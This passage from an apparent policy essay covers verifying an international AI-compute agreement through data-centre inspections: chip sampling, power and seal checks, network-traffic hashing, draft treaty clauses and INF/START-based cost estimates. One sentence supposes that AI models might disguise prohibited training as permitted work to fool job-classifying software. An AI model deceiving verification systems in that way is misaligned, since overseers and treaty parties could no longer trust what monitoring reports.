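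Defenders of inspections can point out that governments have accepted intrusive inspections when they were frightened enough. According to Finke, NPT members agreed to IAEA inspections that might otherwise have seemed too expensive or too great an infringement of sovereignty because they feared nuclear war. I think fear better explains why a state might sign an agreement than why it would keep admitting inspectors, since a state that leaves an AI agreement has quite possibly decided that the danger was exaggerated.

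A better reply is that a survival clause costs the departing state only some secrecy, for a time, and gives it the same protection if another party leaves first. Let p be the chance that a government will be the one to leave, q the chance that its rival will, c the cost of being inspected after leaving, and b the value of being able to inspect the rival. The clause is worth accepting if

q × b > p × c.

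When two states are evenly matched, p and q are about equal, and the choice depends on whether seeing the rival's data centres is worth more than hiding one's own. The choice is harder for the leader. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Inspections of American data centres would therefore reveal more, which raises c, and the United States might think it needs a warning less, which lowers b. Limiting what inspectors can see would lower c. A short inspection period would also lower c, but it would lower b too, because inspections of the rival would end just as soon.

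The sovereignty objection is also hard to reconcile with the objection that a state could shut inspectors out. If a state can break its promise without consequences, the promise hardly restricts its freedom and gives it little reason to stay out of the agreement. If breaking the promise does have consequences, at least some governments will keep it. A critic can hold both objections only by arguing that the clause would bind scrupulous states but not unscrupulous ones. That is a reasonable concern, particularly for a democracy whose courts and legislature might enforce the clause against its own government. It is a reason to ensure that every party would lose something of value by breaking the clause, so that compliance does not depend on how scrupulous each party is.

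## What inspectors would check at declared data centres

How much a government gives up by admitting inspectors depends on what they may look at. Inspectors could have one of two jobs at a data centre. If the owner has closed the site or removed its AI chips, they confirm that the chips have not come back, much as INF teams confirmed that missiles had not returned to eliminated bases. If the site is still running, they check agreed facts: the number and type of chips, the power supply, the network links, the seals and, if the parties allow it, the kind of work the chips are doing.

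*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight detailed proposals for AI agreements and found that seven include on-site inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the clearest account of a visit. It describes how American officials or private auditors could check that exported chips are still where the buyer said they would be. Inspectors from a treaty partner could use the same routine with small changes.

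### Confirming that a closed site stays closed

On the first visit after a closure, inspectors mostly match records. The owner gives them the serial numbers of the chips that left and says where each one went. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, broken, surplus and retired chips count as working chips until inspectors certify their destruction, so each chip that left must appear on another site's list or on a destruction certificate.

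On later visits, inspectors check that the halls are still empty and that nobody has installed new servers or cooling equipment. Power readings are especially useful because an empty building draws little electricity. An unexplained megawatt is easy to notice there, but normal variation in power use could hide it at a large working site.

The owner could also leave the chips in place and switch them off. Scher and colleagues would require this wherever inspectors cannot tell whether the chips are doing prohibited work. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this is easy to check. AI chips need racks, cooling and network equipment, so chips stacked on a table are plainly not in use. Inspectors also have to account for backup generators. The drawbacks are that idle chips earn nothing and their owner can switch them on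 again.

### A visit to a working site

**Site plan.** Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company submit an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records, and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. For a short-notice visit, the parties would need to have these documents on file already, because asking for them would reveal the target. The inspectors then walk through the building with the site plan and look for rooms that are not on it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors could also visit new data centres during construction, as the IAEA does at some nuclear facilities to rule out hidden rooms and piping.

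Inspectors count the servers and open some of them to confirm how many chips each holds. Even if the records are poor, the count can help inspectors notice a large discrepancy, such as a building that plainly has no room for the very large number of chips it is supposed to hold.

**Serial numbers.** The team picks entries from the list at random and finds those chips in the racks. This also stops the host from showing the same chips at two sites. But a matching label doesn't prove that the hardware is genuine. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers that had already gone to China.

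Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check the identity of their guides, look for tampering with the labels, and test whether the equipment works. A stronger check is *attestation*, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a built-in secret key. Some current chips, including Nvidia's H100, have such a key. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the key is safe, because a government with physical access to the chip could extract it and use it to make another chip pass as the original.

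**Power and cooling.** Scher and Thiergart put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts for each chip with its share of the server. Suppose that a site with 100,000 listed H100s draws 160 megawatts after allowing for cooling. The extra 30 megawatts could supply

30,000 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 23,000

undeclared chips. But 1,000 undeclared chips would add only 1 per cent to the total, too little to notice. The method works less well if the site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other computers.

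**Seals and network links.** Inspectors check the seals that earlier teams left on cabinets, doors and cameras, and ask about any that are broken. They also compare the network cables and switches with the plan. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities.

**Workload checks** come last because they are the most intrusive and the least developed. In the simplest version, inspectors read the operator's log of jobs and judge whether it is plausible. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. A stronger method is to repeat a small part of a logged job. The operator saves copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the data and settings. A computer that both sides trust starts from one saved copy, repeats the training, and checks that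 the result matches the next copy.

The team finishes with a written report, as INF teams did, listing the chips it checked and any discrepancies.

MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of Scher and Thiergart's paper, says that counting chips, examining them for tampering and installing cameras could start almost immediately. The estimates in years in the table are Scher and Thiergart's, from November 2024. They have low confidence in these estimates, which assume political support on the scale of the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks.

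| Step | What it can reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Site plan and walk-through | Undeclared rooms | Now |
| Chip count | Missing or extra servers | Now |
| Serial-number sample | Missing or wrong chips, if the labels are genuine | Now |
| Attestation secure against a state | Replicas and swapped chips | 1 to 3 years |
| Power reading for the whole site | Large undeclared loads | Now |
| Sensors on racks or chips | Unusual activity | 1 to 3 years |
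| Seals and cameras | Tampering between visits | Now |
| Limits on links between chips | Preparation for large training runs | Minor changes to existing equipment |
| Repeating part of a logged job | False entries in the log | 1 to 5 years |
| Data centre trusted by both sides | Needed to repeat jobs without exposing secrets | 1 to 6 years |

### How many chips to check

Suppose that 1 per cent of the chips on a site's list are missing or misdescribed. One random check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a good entry. The chance that *n* checks find at least one bad entry is

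1 − 0.99^n.

For this to reach 95 per cent, *n* must be at least

ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

so inspectors need 299 checks. The formula has the same purpose as the one for choosing missile sites, but here the inspectors draw from chips within one site. The size of the site hardly matters. At a site with 1,000 chips, about 260 checks would be enough, because inspectors would not pick the same chip twice and would get through a good part of the list.

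| Share of the list that is wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Bad entries at a site with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 |

The result assumes that the host cannot predict the inspectors' choice or move chips during the check. Inspectors could freeze all movement on arrival and then roll dice in front of the escorts to pick the numbers. This would also reassure the host that the inspectors were not steering towards sensitive racks.

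The calculation also assumes that a check always exposes a bad entry. If inspectors recognise a replica only half the time, they need 598 checks. If they read only the stickers, a good replica will pass every check.

A less obvious assumption is that inspectors choose each chip separately. Many servers hold eight AI chips, so a team in a hurry might open 38 servers and check all 304 chips inside. That looks like a sample of more than 299. But a cheating host would probably remove whole servers. If 1 per cent of the servers are bad, the chance of opening at least one of them is only

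1 − 0.99^38 ≈ 0.32.

The team therefore has to spread its 299 checks across the whole site.

A clean sample can still miss a few wrong entries in the list. If 1 per cent or more of the entries were wrong, a sample this clean would occur at most one time in 20. Even 1 per cent matters at the largest sites, because a thousand missing H100s, running elsewhere at half their peak speed, could reach the training limit of 10^24 operations in about 23 days. At a large site it is therefore worth counting all the servers and using the sample to catch substitutes.

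An honest host's list can also contain errors. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year because of faults. If a host updates its list every 90 days, about 0.11 per cent of the entries could be out of date just before an update. Inspectors who checked a sample of 299 chips at that point would have a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one mismatch, even at an honest site. The host should be able to explain the mismatch with its repair records, so inspectors should ask about a single wrong serial number before making an accusation.

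### Watching the site between visits

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The lack of continuous monitoring is a serious limit because a large training run may take less than a month.

Cameras can supplement inspectors' checks by showing whether anyone has moved chips, opened a sealed cabinet or changed the cables. They don't need to show screens or documents. Avellar and Grunewald would place each camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampered with one would be recorded. Because they worry that AI could replace a live picture with a convincing fake, they also suggest encrypted video that the inspectors control, unannounced requests to staff during a live session, and laser scanners that detect movement independently of the cameras.

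Inspectors could also monitor the exits for chips, as they did for missiles at Votkinsk. Scher and Thiergart think existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough for this if both sides could watch them. A trained model, however, can be copied out over a network cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway computes a *hash* of the traffic, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not disclose them. The other country receives only the hashes, but it can later pick some of them and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility for checking.

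The gateway would let each side verify the other's equipment without trusting its processors. It splits the light in the optical fibre, so the operator can see exactly what the foreign inspectors receive. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway would hinder sending out the results of secret work but would not directly detect work whose results stayed in the building. It also depends on physical monitoring to confirm that no other cable leaves the site.

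Inspectors could instead locate the chips themselves. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Developers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own. The method does not work for chips in storage or in transit, and a skilled opponent may be able to manipulate the delays. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking an owner to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which would save inspectors a journey.

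### Which sites go on the list

A size threshold determines which sites a state has to declare. Scher and colleagues measure their 16-H100 limit by speed or memory, and count chips in different buildings as one cluster if fast links connect them. Without the rule on linked chips, an owner could list a large site as several small ones.

The threshold should depend on the training limit. One reasonable test is that an unlisted site should need at least a year to reach the limit. At half its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.6 × 10^22 operations a year. For a limit of 10^24, the threshold would then be

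10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^22) ≈ 63 chips.

For a limit of 10^26 it would be about 6,300. The lower figure covers many more sites, which are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues think finding sites with fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult.

New sites join the list when they cross the threshold. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state updates its register every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors must be able to reach every site from an airport with scheduled international flights within 12 hours. A state that spreads its chips over too many places to monitor can be told to consolidate them.

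A site that closes or drops just below the threshold should stay on the list, marked as formerly declared. Otherwise a state could end inspections by emptying a building for a week.

A survival clause that keeps the duty to declare would still require a state to list any data centre it builds after leaving the agreement. But if the clause allows inspections only at older sites and at sites that received chips from them, the state could fill a new data centre with newly bought chips and never admit an inspector. Opening every new site to inspection would close this gap, but it would place a much broader obligation on a state that is trying to leave. If the parties reject that, the other states could at least use the declaration to decide where to point their satellites.

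**Rented capacity abroad.** A company can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. If that country belongs to the agreement, it declares the site and admits inspectors. Scher and colleagues would let countries outside the agreement rent chips in member countries, because inspectors would already be monitoring those chips. Inspection is harder when a member's company rents chips in a country outside the agreement. The member cannot open another country's territory to inspectors, but it can forbid its companies to rent there unless the site's owner has agreed to inspections. It can also require them to report large contracts. Audits of how much capacity cloud providers supply to each customer would help check those reports. Avellar and Grunewald describe such audits as a new method and rate their effectiveness as medium.

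**Military sites.** Armed forces and intelligence agencies may refuse any monitoring. Scher and colleagues would allow a lighter regime at sensitive sites, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners, though they admit different rules for different sites could seem unfair. A complete exemption would be worse, because a state could move its largest training runs to a military base. An AI agreement could instead cap the share of a state's chips at sites with lighter inspections, much as the INF Treaty capped launchers at its exempt research sites.

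To find undeclared sites, Baker and colleagues would rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence, helped by satellite images and suppliers' records. Tracking new chips from the factory would make secret sites harder to equip. The list of sites will depend heavily on honest declarations at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, using public sources, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of large data centres gives the location of only 15 per cent.

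### Protecting what inspectors should not see

Harack and colleagues call the basic problem a trade-off between transparency and security, because the host may become less safe as inspectors see more. A data centre has at least three kinds of secret. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Customer data may belong to thousands of companies and individuals with no connection to the agreement. The security layout shows where the guards, cameras and locks are, which would help a thief or saboteur.

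Inspectors can count chips without touching a keyboard, so the count exposes no weights or customer data, but it does expose the layout. The host could reduce this harm through managed access, by covering screens and unrelated equipment, choosing the route between racks, and keeping the detailed plans in a safe at the site. It could also take the photographs itself, as INF hosts did. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors at a training facility may not remove data or storage devices.

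The rules should also require a host that closes a room to show in another way whether it contains AI chips. For example, the host could let one inspector look through the door or show that the room has no power supply large enough for a cluster. Hosts had a similar duty under the INF Treaty when inspectors found a covered object as big as a missile.

Workload checks risk revealing more because a person or a machine has to examine the code and data. The jointly trusted facility that Harack and colleagues propose would release only the answer to an agreed question. Baker and colleagues consider both human and AI auditors. Human auditors can follow up an odd result with a new test, but they remember what they saw. The parties could restrict what these auditors report, or even physically isolate auditors who volunteer for it. If AI auditors become reliable enough for the job, the parties could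 use them and wipe their memory afterwards.

### When the same chips can do permitted and prohibited work

Inspectors could confirm every chip on the list and still not know whether a site was breaking the agreement. MIRI notes that most chips that run AI models can also train them. Cankaya and colleagues consider computing power much more "dual-use" (suited to both permitted and prohibited purposes) than nuclear weapons materials. The inspectors at Votkinsk had a similar problem with the SS-25, but they could measure a difference between that legal missile and the banned one.

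The objection does not apply to a site that no longer has chips. At a working site, the number of chips still limits how large a training run can be completed in a given time. A thousand H100s at half speed would need more than six years for a training run of 10^26 operations, whatever their owner intended. At larger sites, inspectors would need to check more than the number of chips.

The most practical option today is to restrict the links between chips. With current methods, chips that train a large model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer text questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site's chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables and switches, seal them, and leave cameras behind, without needing to see any code.

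This slows large training runs but does not rule out smaller ones. One group of 128 H100s could still reach 10^24 operations by itself in about six months. The slow links would also interfere with some permitted services, such as those that handle images and video. New training methods may need less communication, and Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency.

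Power readings could provide some further evidence. An inspector could watch the chips while reviewing the code for a permitted job, record the pattern of power use, and compare later readings with it. Without that reference, Scher and Thiergart think, a government could disguise training, perhaps by accepting a 20 per cent slowdown. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that users or AI models might similarly deceive software that classifies jobs by disguising a prohibited job as a permitted one. Baker and colleagues conclude that such broad measurements are too coarse to be relied on alone.

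A more demanding method is to account for all of a site's computing time. Suppose that 100,000 chips run for 30 days, which gives 72 million chip-hours, and that verified jobs explain 70 million of them. The site looks 97 per cent clean. But at half speed the remaining two million chip-hours are enough for

2,000,000 × 3,600 × 5 × 10^14 = 3.6 × 10^24 operations,

more than three times Scher and colleagues' limit. At a site with 1,000 chips, the same 3 per cent would leave room for only a hundredth as much. The larger the site, the smaller the unexplained share has to be.

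Some uses of a finished model may also be dangerous, such as having it do research on better AI. Scher and colleagues consider a ban on such uses much harder to verify than a ban on training. They were not very worried about this in August 2025, when existing models did not seem able to contribute much to that research. Models now do a growing share of it, so the problem is more urgent than when they wrote their draft.

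For now, the objection holds for large working sites. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computations. Until they can, an agreement that depends on knowing what the chips are doing has to restrict their connections, switch some of them off or accept considerable doubt. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the last resort at declared sites, since an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point.

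After a state has withdrawn and the training limit has lapsed, inspectors only have to report what they find. A sudden rise in the number of chips, or fast new links between groups of chips that used to be separate, would be a useful warning whatever the owner said the chips were for.

### Draft wording for scope and permitted activities

The wording below would accompany a survival clause. T is the size threshold, which the parties would derive from their training limit, and S is the maximum share of chips at sensitive sites. Inspectors would check the kind of work only by methods that the parties have listed in an annex, so the parties can adopt new methods without a new treaty.

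1. **Declared sites.** Each Party shall list every site on its territory that holds AI chips with a combined capacity above T H100-equivalents, whoever owns or uses them. Sites whose chips work together over fast links count as one site. The Party shall update the list every 90 days. It shall give 14 days' notice before moving chips into or out of a listed site, except to replace faulty chips one for one.

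2. **Chips that count.** Chips that are in storage, switched off or broken count towards the total until inspectors certify their destruction.

3. **Formerly declared sites.** A site that closes or falls below the threshold stays on the list as a formerly declared site until every inspection period that applies to it has ended.

4. **Capacity abroad.** Each Party shall report any contract under which it, or a company under its jurisdiction, uses more than T H100-equivalents in another state. It shall forbid such contracts in states outside this Agreement unless the site's owner has consented to inspections under this Article.

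5. **Sensitive sites.** A Party may designate military and intelligence sites as sensitive if they hold no more than S per cent of its declared capacity. Inspectors may still verify the number of chips, the power supply and the seals at these sites, by methods that the Parties agree in advance.

6. **Working sites.** Inspectors may compare the site with its plan, count the servers and chips, and select up to 300 chips at random for examination. They may ask the host to switch on a selected chip and confirm its identity. They may also read power and cooling meters, examine network links, and check or replace agreed seals and cameras.

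7. **Kind of work.** Inspectors may check what the chips are doing only by the methods in the Annex on Workloads. If those methods cannot answer a question, the host may answer it by switching off the chips concerned and letting inspectors confirm that they stay off.

8. **Closed sites.** Inspectors may enter any space that could hold an AI server, and may check that the site's power, cooling and network connections are consistent with its closure. The host shall show where each removed chip went.

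9. **Managed access.** The host may cover equipment, screens and documents that are unrelated to the inspection. If this prevents inspectors from answering an agreed question, the host shall provide another way to answer it. Inspectors shall not copy or remove model weights, code, customer data or storage devices.

10. **Discrepancies.** The host may explain a discrepancy with repair or delivery records before the inspectors leave. Inspectors shall report any that remain to the Parties' joint commission.

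11. **Effect after withdrawal.** For a Party that has withdrawn, this Article gives inspectors a right to establish and report facts. It does not limit the work that the Party's data centres may do.

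## Staff, travel and cost of a data-centre inspection schedule

Early in 1988, American planners thought the new On-Site Inspection Agency would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year for the INF inspections, according to Harahan. The agency started that February with about 40 military staff and a few civilians. It had 241 staff in 1990 and 517 in 1991. By 1991 it was also preparing for START I and for agreements on conventional forces, chemical weapons and nuclear tests, so the 1990 figure is a better guide to what the INF Treaty needed. In the year to May 1990, the agency made 102 inspections abroad, escorted Soviet inspectors on 46 inspections, and ran the monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna.

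US consumer prices are now roughly 2.6 times what they were in 1989 and 1990, so $120 million then is about $310 million today.

### What the visits and the portals cost

The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) separates one-time costs from yearly ones, and the cost of visits from the cost of portal monitoring. Its INF figures draw on two years of experience, while its START figures are forecasts made a year before the treaty was signed. The table shows both sets of figures multiplied by 2.6.

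| American costs, in millions of 2026 dollars | INF Treaty | START I |
|---|---|---|
| **One-time** | | |
| Destroying weapons and watching the other side do so | 180–430 | 700–2,960 |
| Baseline, close-out and similar visits | 65–210 | 40–195 |
| Setting up portal monitoring | 390–415 | 180–1,170 |
| Planning and research | 145–300 | 145–430 |
| Total | 780–1,350 | 1,070–4,760 |
| **Yearly** | | |
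| Short-notice and suspect-site visits | 5–30 | 25–410 |
| Portal monitoring | 80–130 | 210–545 |
| Management | 15–40 | 25–65 |
| Total | 90–195 | 260–1,015 |

Portal monitoring was the largest yearly expense under both treaties. The START forecast assumed four or five monitored plants on each side. This was far too many, since Russia never used its right to monitor a plant in the United States.

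The estimate for a single visit is easy to reconstruct. The Congressional Budget Office assumed ten people at $250 a day each, away for up to seven days, and doubled the time to cover preparation, debriefing and rest:

10 × 7 × 2 × $250 = $35,000.

Travel added between $12,000 and $80,000.

Hosting inspections could cost more than conducting them. In today's money, American visits to Soviet bases would cost $3 million to $5 million a year, and Soviet visits to American bases up to $26 million. At Magna, the United States reportedly spent about $100 million ($260 million today) to stop Soviet inspectors from eavesdropping on communications in the area. Krass (1996) explains in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* that hosts had to prepare each base to protect its legitimate secrets because they assumed most visitors were trained intelligence officers.

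The inspections cost less than forecast. Krass cites the government's auditors, who in 1991 expected the remaining ten years of American quota visits to cost $7.5 million, or $60,000 for each of the 125 visits (about $156,000 today). The auditors put the two portals at $12.4 million a year in 1989 dollars, compared with a forecast of $30 million to $50 million. Even so, the portals cost almost 14 times as much as a year with 15 visits, and Krass doubted that the added benefit was worth it. A 1992 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses estimated that monitoring over the treaty's whole life would cost $490 million. The budget office had expected at least $775 million, though its total also covered destroying American missiles. The destruction cost $128 million, near the top of the forecast range, partly because the army first flew its Pershings home from West Germany.

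Some of the apparent saving arises because the reported costs are incomplete. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress, warned in *Arms Control* (1991) that the costs were hard to identify. Agencies did not always record treaty work separately, and the figures left out the salaries of full-time military staff, some civilians and everyone on temporary duty. Krass thought such hidden costs would typically add a few per cent. That seems low if they include military pay, since one team's pay and allowances could come to $35,000 on a $60,000 visit.

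The INF Treaty also saved money, because the armed forces no longer had to staff and maintain the missiles. The auditors put the American saving at $219 million for 1988 and $240 million for 1989. Inspections of working data centres would bring no such saving, because the owner would keep running the site. The owner would also lose some income whenever inspectors interrupted operations.

### Who paid for what

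Under both treaties, the inspecting side paid for its own staff and aircraft on ordinary visits, and the host paid for escorts, meals, lodging and local transport. For portal monitoring, the inspecting side paid for its team's whole stay.

START I needed a system of accounts because the host often supplied things that the inspecting side had to pay for, such as aircraft fuel and the monitors' housing. The parties agreed on one in February 1995, two months after the treaty took effect. The U.S. Department of State's *Annex 14 Settlement of Accounts* (2002) sets out how it worked:

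1. Every three months, each side sent the other an itemised list of what it had supplied.
2. The two sides compared the lists one category at a time. If they had supplied goods and services of similar quantity and quality, no money changed hands.
3. If not, the side that had spent more sent a bill for the difference, twice a year.
4. The other side had seven days to dispute the bill and 30 days to pay. An undisputed bill began to attract interest if it was still unpaid after 180 days.

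The parties agreed on set prices for some flights, which saved them from arguing over the cost of Russian aviation fuel at a time of high inflation. Flying monitors between the point of entry and a missile plant cost $15,000, and a cargo flight with their supplies cost $36,000.

Offsetting the two sides' inspection costs against each other works well when both do roughly the same amount of inspecting. It worked less well for the one-sided monitoring at Votkinsk. A Belarusian policy statement of February 1995, printed in *JCIC Correspondence*, also refers to a special agreement on reimbursing the costs of American inspections in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. An AI agreement with a poorer member could also provide for reimbursement.

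### A five-year schedule

No complete public count of large AI data centres in the United States and China appears to exist. Dividing Epoch AI's world total of 20.2 million leading AI chips into sites of 100,000 would give about 200 sites. This schedule assumes 120 declared sites in the United States and 60 in China. Both numbers are guesses that depend heavily on the size threshold. At 10,000 chips a site, the same world total would fill about 2,000 sites, too many for teams to visit regularly. Smaller sites would need cameras and remote checks on the chips' location, with only occasional visits.

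The INF quota fell from 20 visits a year to 15 and then 10 over thirteen years. A five-year schedule with the same pattern would have one year at the highest quota, two at the middle and two at the lowest. At the INF quotas, each side would make 70 visits, and an American site would have only a 46 per cent chance of ever being visited. The schedule below doubles the quotas.

| Year | Visits by each side | Share of Chinese sites | Share of American sites | Team-days abroad | Inspectors | All staff |
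|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 67% | 33% | 280 | 40 | 120 |
| 2 | 30 | 50% | 25% | 210 | 30 | 100 |
| 3 | 30 | 50% | 25% | 210 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 20 | 33% | 17% | 140 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 | 20 | 33% | 17% | 140 | 20 | 80 |

If inspectors choose different sites by lot each year, the chance that a given Chinese site receives at least one visit in the five years is

1 − (20/60) × (30/60)² × (40/60)² ≈ 0.96.

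The figure for an American site is 0.74. Equal quotas would therefore favour the United States, the reverse of the INF pattern, and China would probably notice. China would need twice as many visits to get the same coverage, and American companies would dislike the extra visits.

Even the larger quota allows an average of only 2.3 visits to each Chinese site in five years. A large training run can take less than a month, so such infrequent visits would mainly serve to confirm the list of chips and check the seals and cameras used to monitor the site between inspections.

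### How many people it would take

The staffing figures assume teams of ten, as under the INF Treaty, and seven days abroad for each visit: two for the flights, two for the point of entry and the journey to the site, and three for the inspection. An INF team had only 24 hours on site, but a large data centre takes longer. Checking a sample of 299 chips, at 15 minutes each for four pairs of inspectors, would take

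299 × 15 ÷ 60 ÷ 4 ≈ 19 hours,

and the team would also have to count the servers and walk through the building.

With another seven days for preparation, debriefing and rest, each visit takes 14 days of an inspector's time. An inspector who makes ten trips a year spends 140 days on them and still has time for training and leave. Forty visits need four teams, or 40 inspectors. Each side would also need about as many escorts for the other side's teams, plus perhaps 40 headquarters staff. In the first year, each side would therefore need about 120 people to cover 40 visits abroad and 40 at home. In 1990 the On-Site Inspection Agency had twice the staff, but it also handled nearly twice as many inspections and two portals.

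A team could save time by visiting two sites on one trip, as START I allowed. If the second visit added six days, two visits would take 20 days instead of 28, and the first year would need about 29 inspectors instead of 40.

### What it would cost

The next table gives the costs to the United States for five years. The unit costs for staff, travel, site preparation and planning are Congressional Budget Office figures multiplied by 2.6. The rest are assumptions.

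| Item | Basis | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 480 staff-years at $150,000 to $300,000 | 72 | 144 |
| Extra pay for AI specialists | Two in each team, paid $500,000 to $3 million a year | 10 | 76 |
| Trips to China | 140 at $31,000 to $208,000 | 4 | 29 |
| Transport of Chinese teams within the United States | 140 visits at $21,000 to $208,000 | 3 | 29 |
| Their meals and lodging | 9,800 person-days at $200 to $500 | 2 | 5 |
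| Preparing American sites | 120 at $130,000 to $2.6 million | 16 | 312 |
| Lost computing time | 140 visits at $144,000 to $4.8 million | 20 | 672 |
| Planning, research and equipment | Same as for the INF Treaty | 143 | 299 |
| Total | | 270 | 1,566 |

One-time costs (site preparation, planning, research and equipment) make up $159 million to $611 million of the total. The remaining costs average $22 million to $191 million a year and would fall along with the quota.

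Lost computing time is the largest item in the high estimate. It assumes that an hour on one chip sells for $2. If inspectors have 1 per cent of a 100,000-chip site switched off at any time during their three days, the owner loses

1,000 × 72 × $2 = $144,000.

If they stop the whole site for a day, the loss is

100,000 × 24 × $2 = $4.8 million.

The budget office's estimate of what disruption would cost an American factory under START also ranged widely, from $260,000 to $13 million in today's money. The cheapest way to control the bill is therefore to limit how many chips inspectors can have switched off at once, rather than to save on air fares, which make up less than 2 per cent of it.

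The cost could exceed this range if a site is next to a sensitive military installation. Securing just one location the way the United States secured Magna would add about $260 million.

Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of half a million dollars for 16 H100s, so the chips for one 100,000-chip data centre cost about $3.1 billion, excluding the building, power supply and cooling. Five years of inspections would cost the United States 9 to 50 per cent of that. If China had the same unit costs, the two countries together would spend $0.5 billion to $3 billion, so even the high estimate is slightly less than the price of the chips at one site.

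Resident inspectors would raise the cost. The two INF portals cost the United States about $32 million a year in today's money, which covered an American team in the Soviet Union and a Soviet team in the United States. At that rate, if each country kept resident teams at five of the other's data centres, the United States would pay about $160 million a year, several times the low estimate for the whole programme of visits. Resident teams therefore make sense only at a few very large sites, if anywhere.

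### Flights, visas and equipment

Under START I, the United States and Russia each had two or three points of entry. Three points of entry in China would serve about 20 sites each, so when a team landed, the host would learn only that the target was one of those 20. More points of entry would shorten the inspectors' journeys, but each would serve fewer sites, so the host could narrow down the target further.

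The START inspection protocol, as published by the State Department, allowed inspectors to arrive on scheduled commercial flights. Soviet INF teams often flew with Aeroflot, which saved money but made their inspections less of a surprise. American auditors later criticised the use of military aircraft for inspections of conventional forces in Europe, which had added about $3 million to the cost. For the data-centre schedule, the gap between the cheapest and most expensive flights is about $25 million over five years. That is a modest price for being able to leave at short notice, though inspectors cannot use a dedicated aircraft if the host closes its airspace to it.

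The INF and START timetables gave the host at least 20 hours between the first notice and the naming of the site. It could use that time to remove chips. Suppose that ten pairs of technicians each take half an hour to pull out a server with eight chips. In 20 hours they could remove

10 × 2 × 20 × 8 = 3,200 chips,

or about 3 per cent of a 100,000-chip site. Cameras at the exits would probably record this. The host could stop a prohibited job much faster, within seconds of the first notice, and no realistic timetable would prevent that. The duty to preserve job logs and power records should therefore begin with the first notice, at every declared site.

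START visas had to be valid for at least 24 months. With 24-month visas, inspectors would need two renewals over five years, unless the host issued visas for the whole period. Replacement inspectors would also need visas quickly. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which has not entered into force, requires a visa within 48 hours of an application or as soon as the team lands. START allowed each side to change up to 30 names on its list of inspectors every 21 days, which would be more than enough for a corps of 40.

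Escorts also checked at the point of entry that the inspectors' equipment could not be used for anything unconnected with the inspection. INF teams could leave their equipment there in sealed containers that were opened only when both sides were present. Tape measures and Polaroid cameras were easy to check, but a laptop, a power meter or a device that reads a chip's identity is much harder because it can hide a transmitter or malicious software. For radiation detectors, START required the inspecting side to hand over one of each item for examination before the first use. AI inspectors could bring two identical sets of equipment to every inspection. The host would choose one to take apart, and the inspectors would use the other.

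The INF Treaty required each inspection team to include at least two speakers of the host's language. Under the same rule, four teams would need eight interpreters, and their escorts would need about as many. The interpreters would have to know networking and power-supply terms in both languages, and few people do.

GAO concluded that a government should have inspectors, escorts and linguists hired and fully trained four to six months before a treaty takes effect, and should fund the work before ratification. It also wanted contractors to have a chance to respond to proposals that affected their property, and cloud companies would surely ask for the same.

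### National inspectors or an international agency

Under the INF and START treaties, each side sent its own officials to inspect the other. The alternative is an international agency with its own staff, like the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors.

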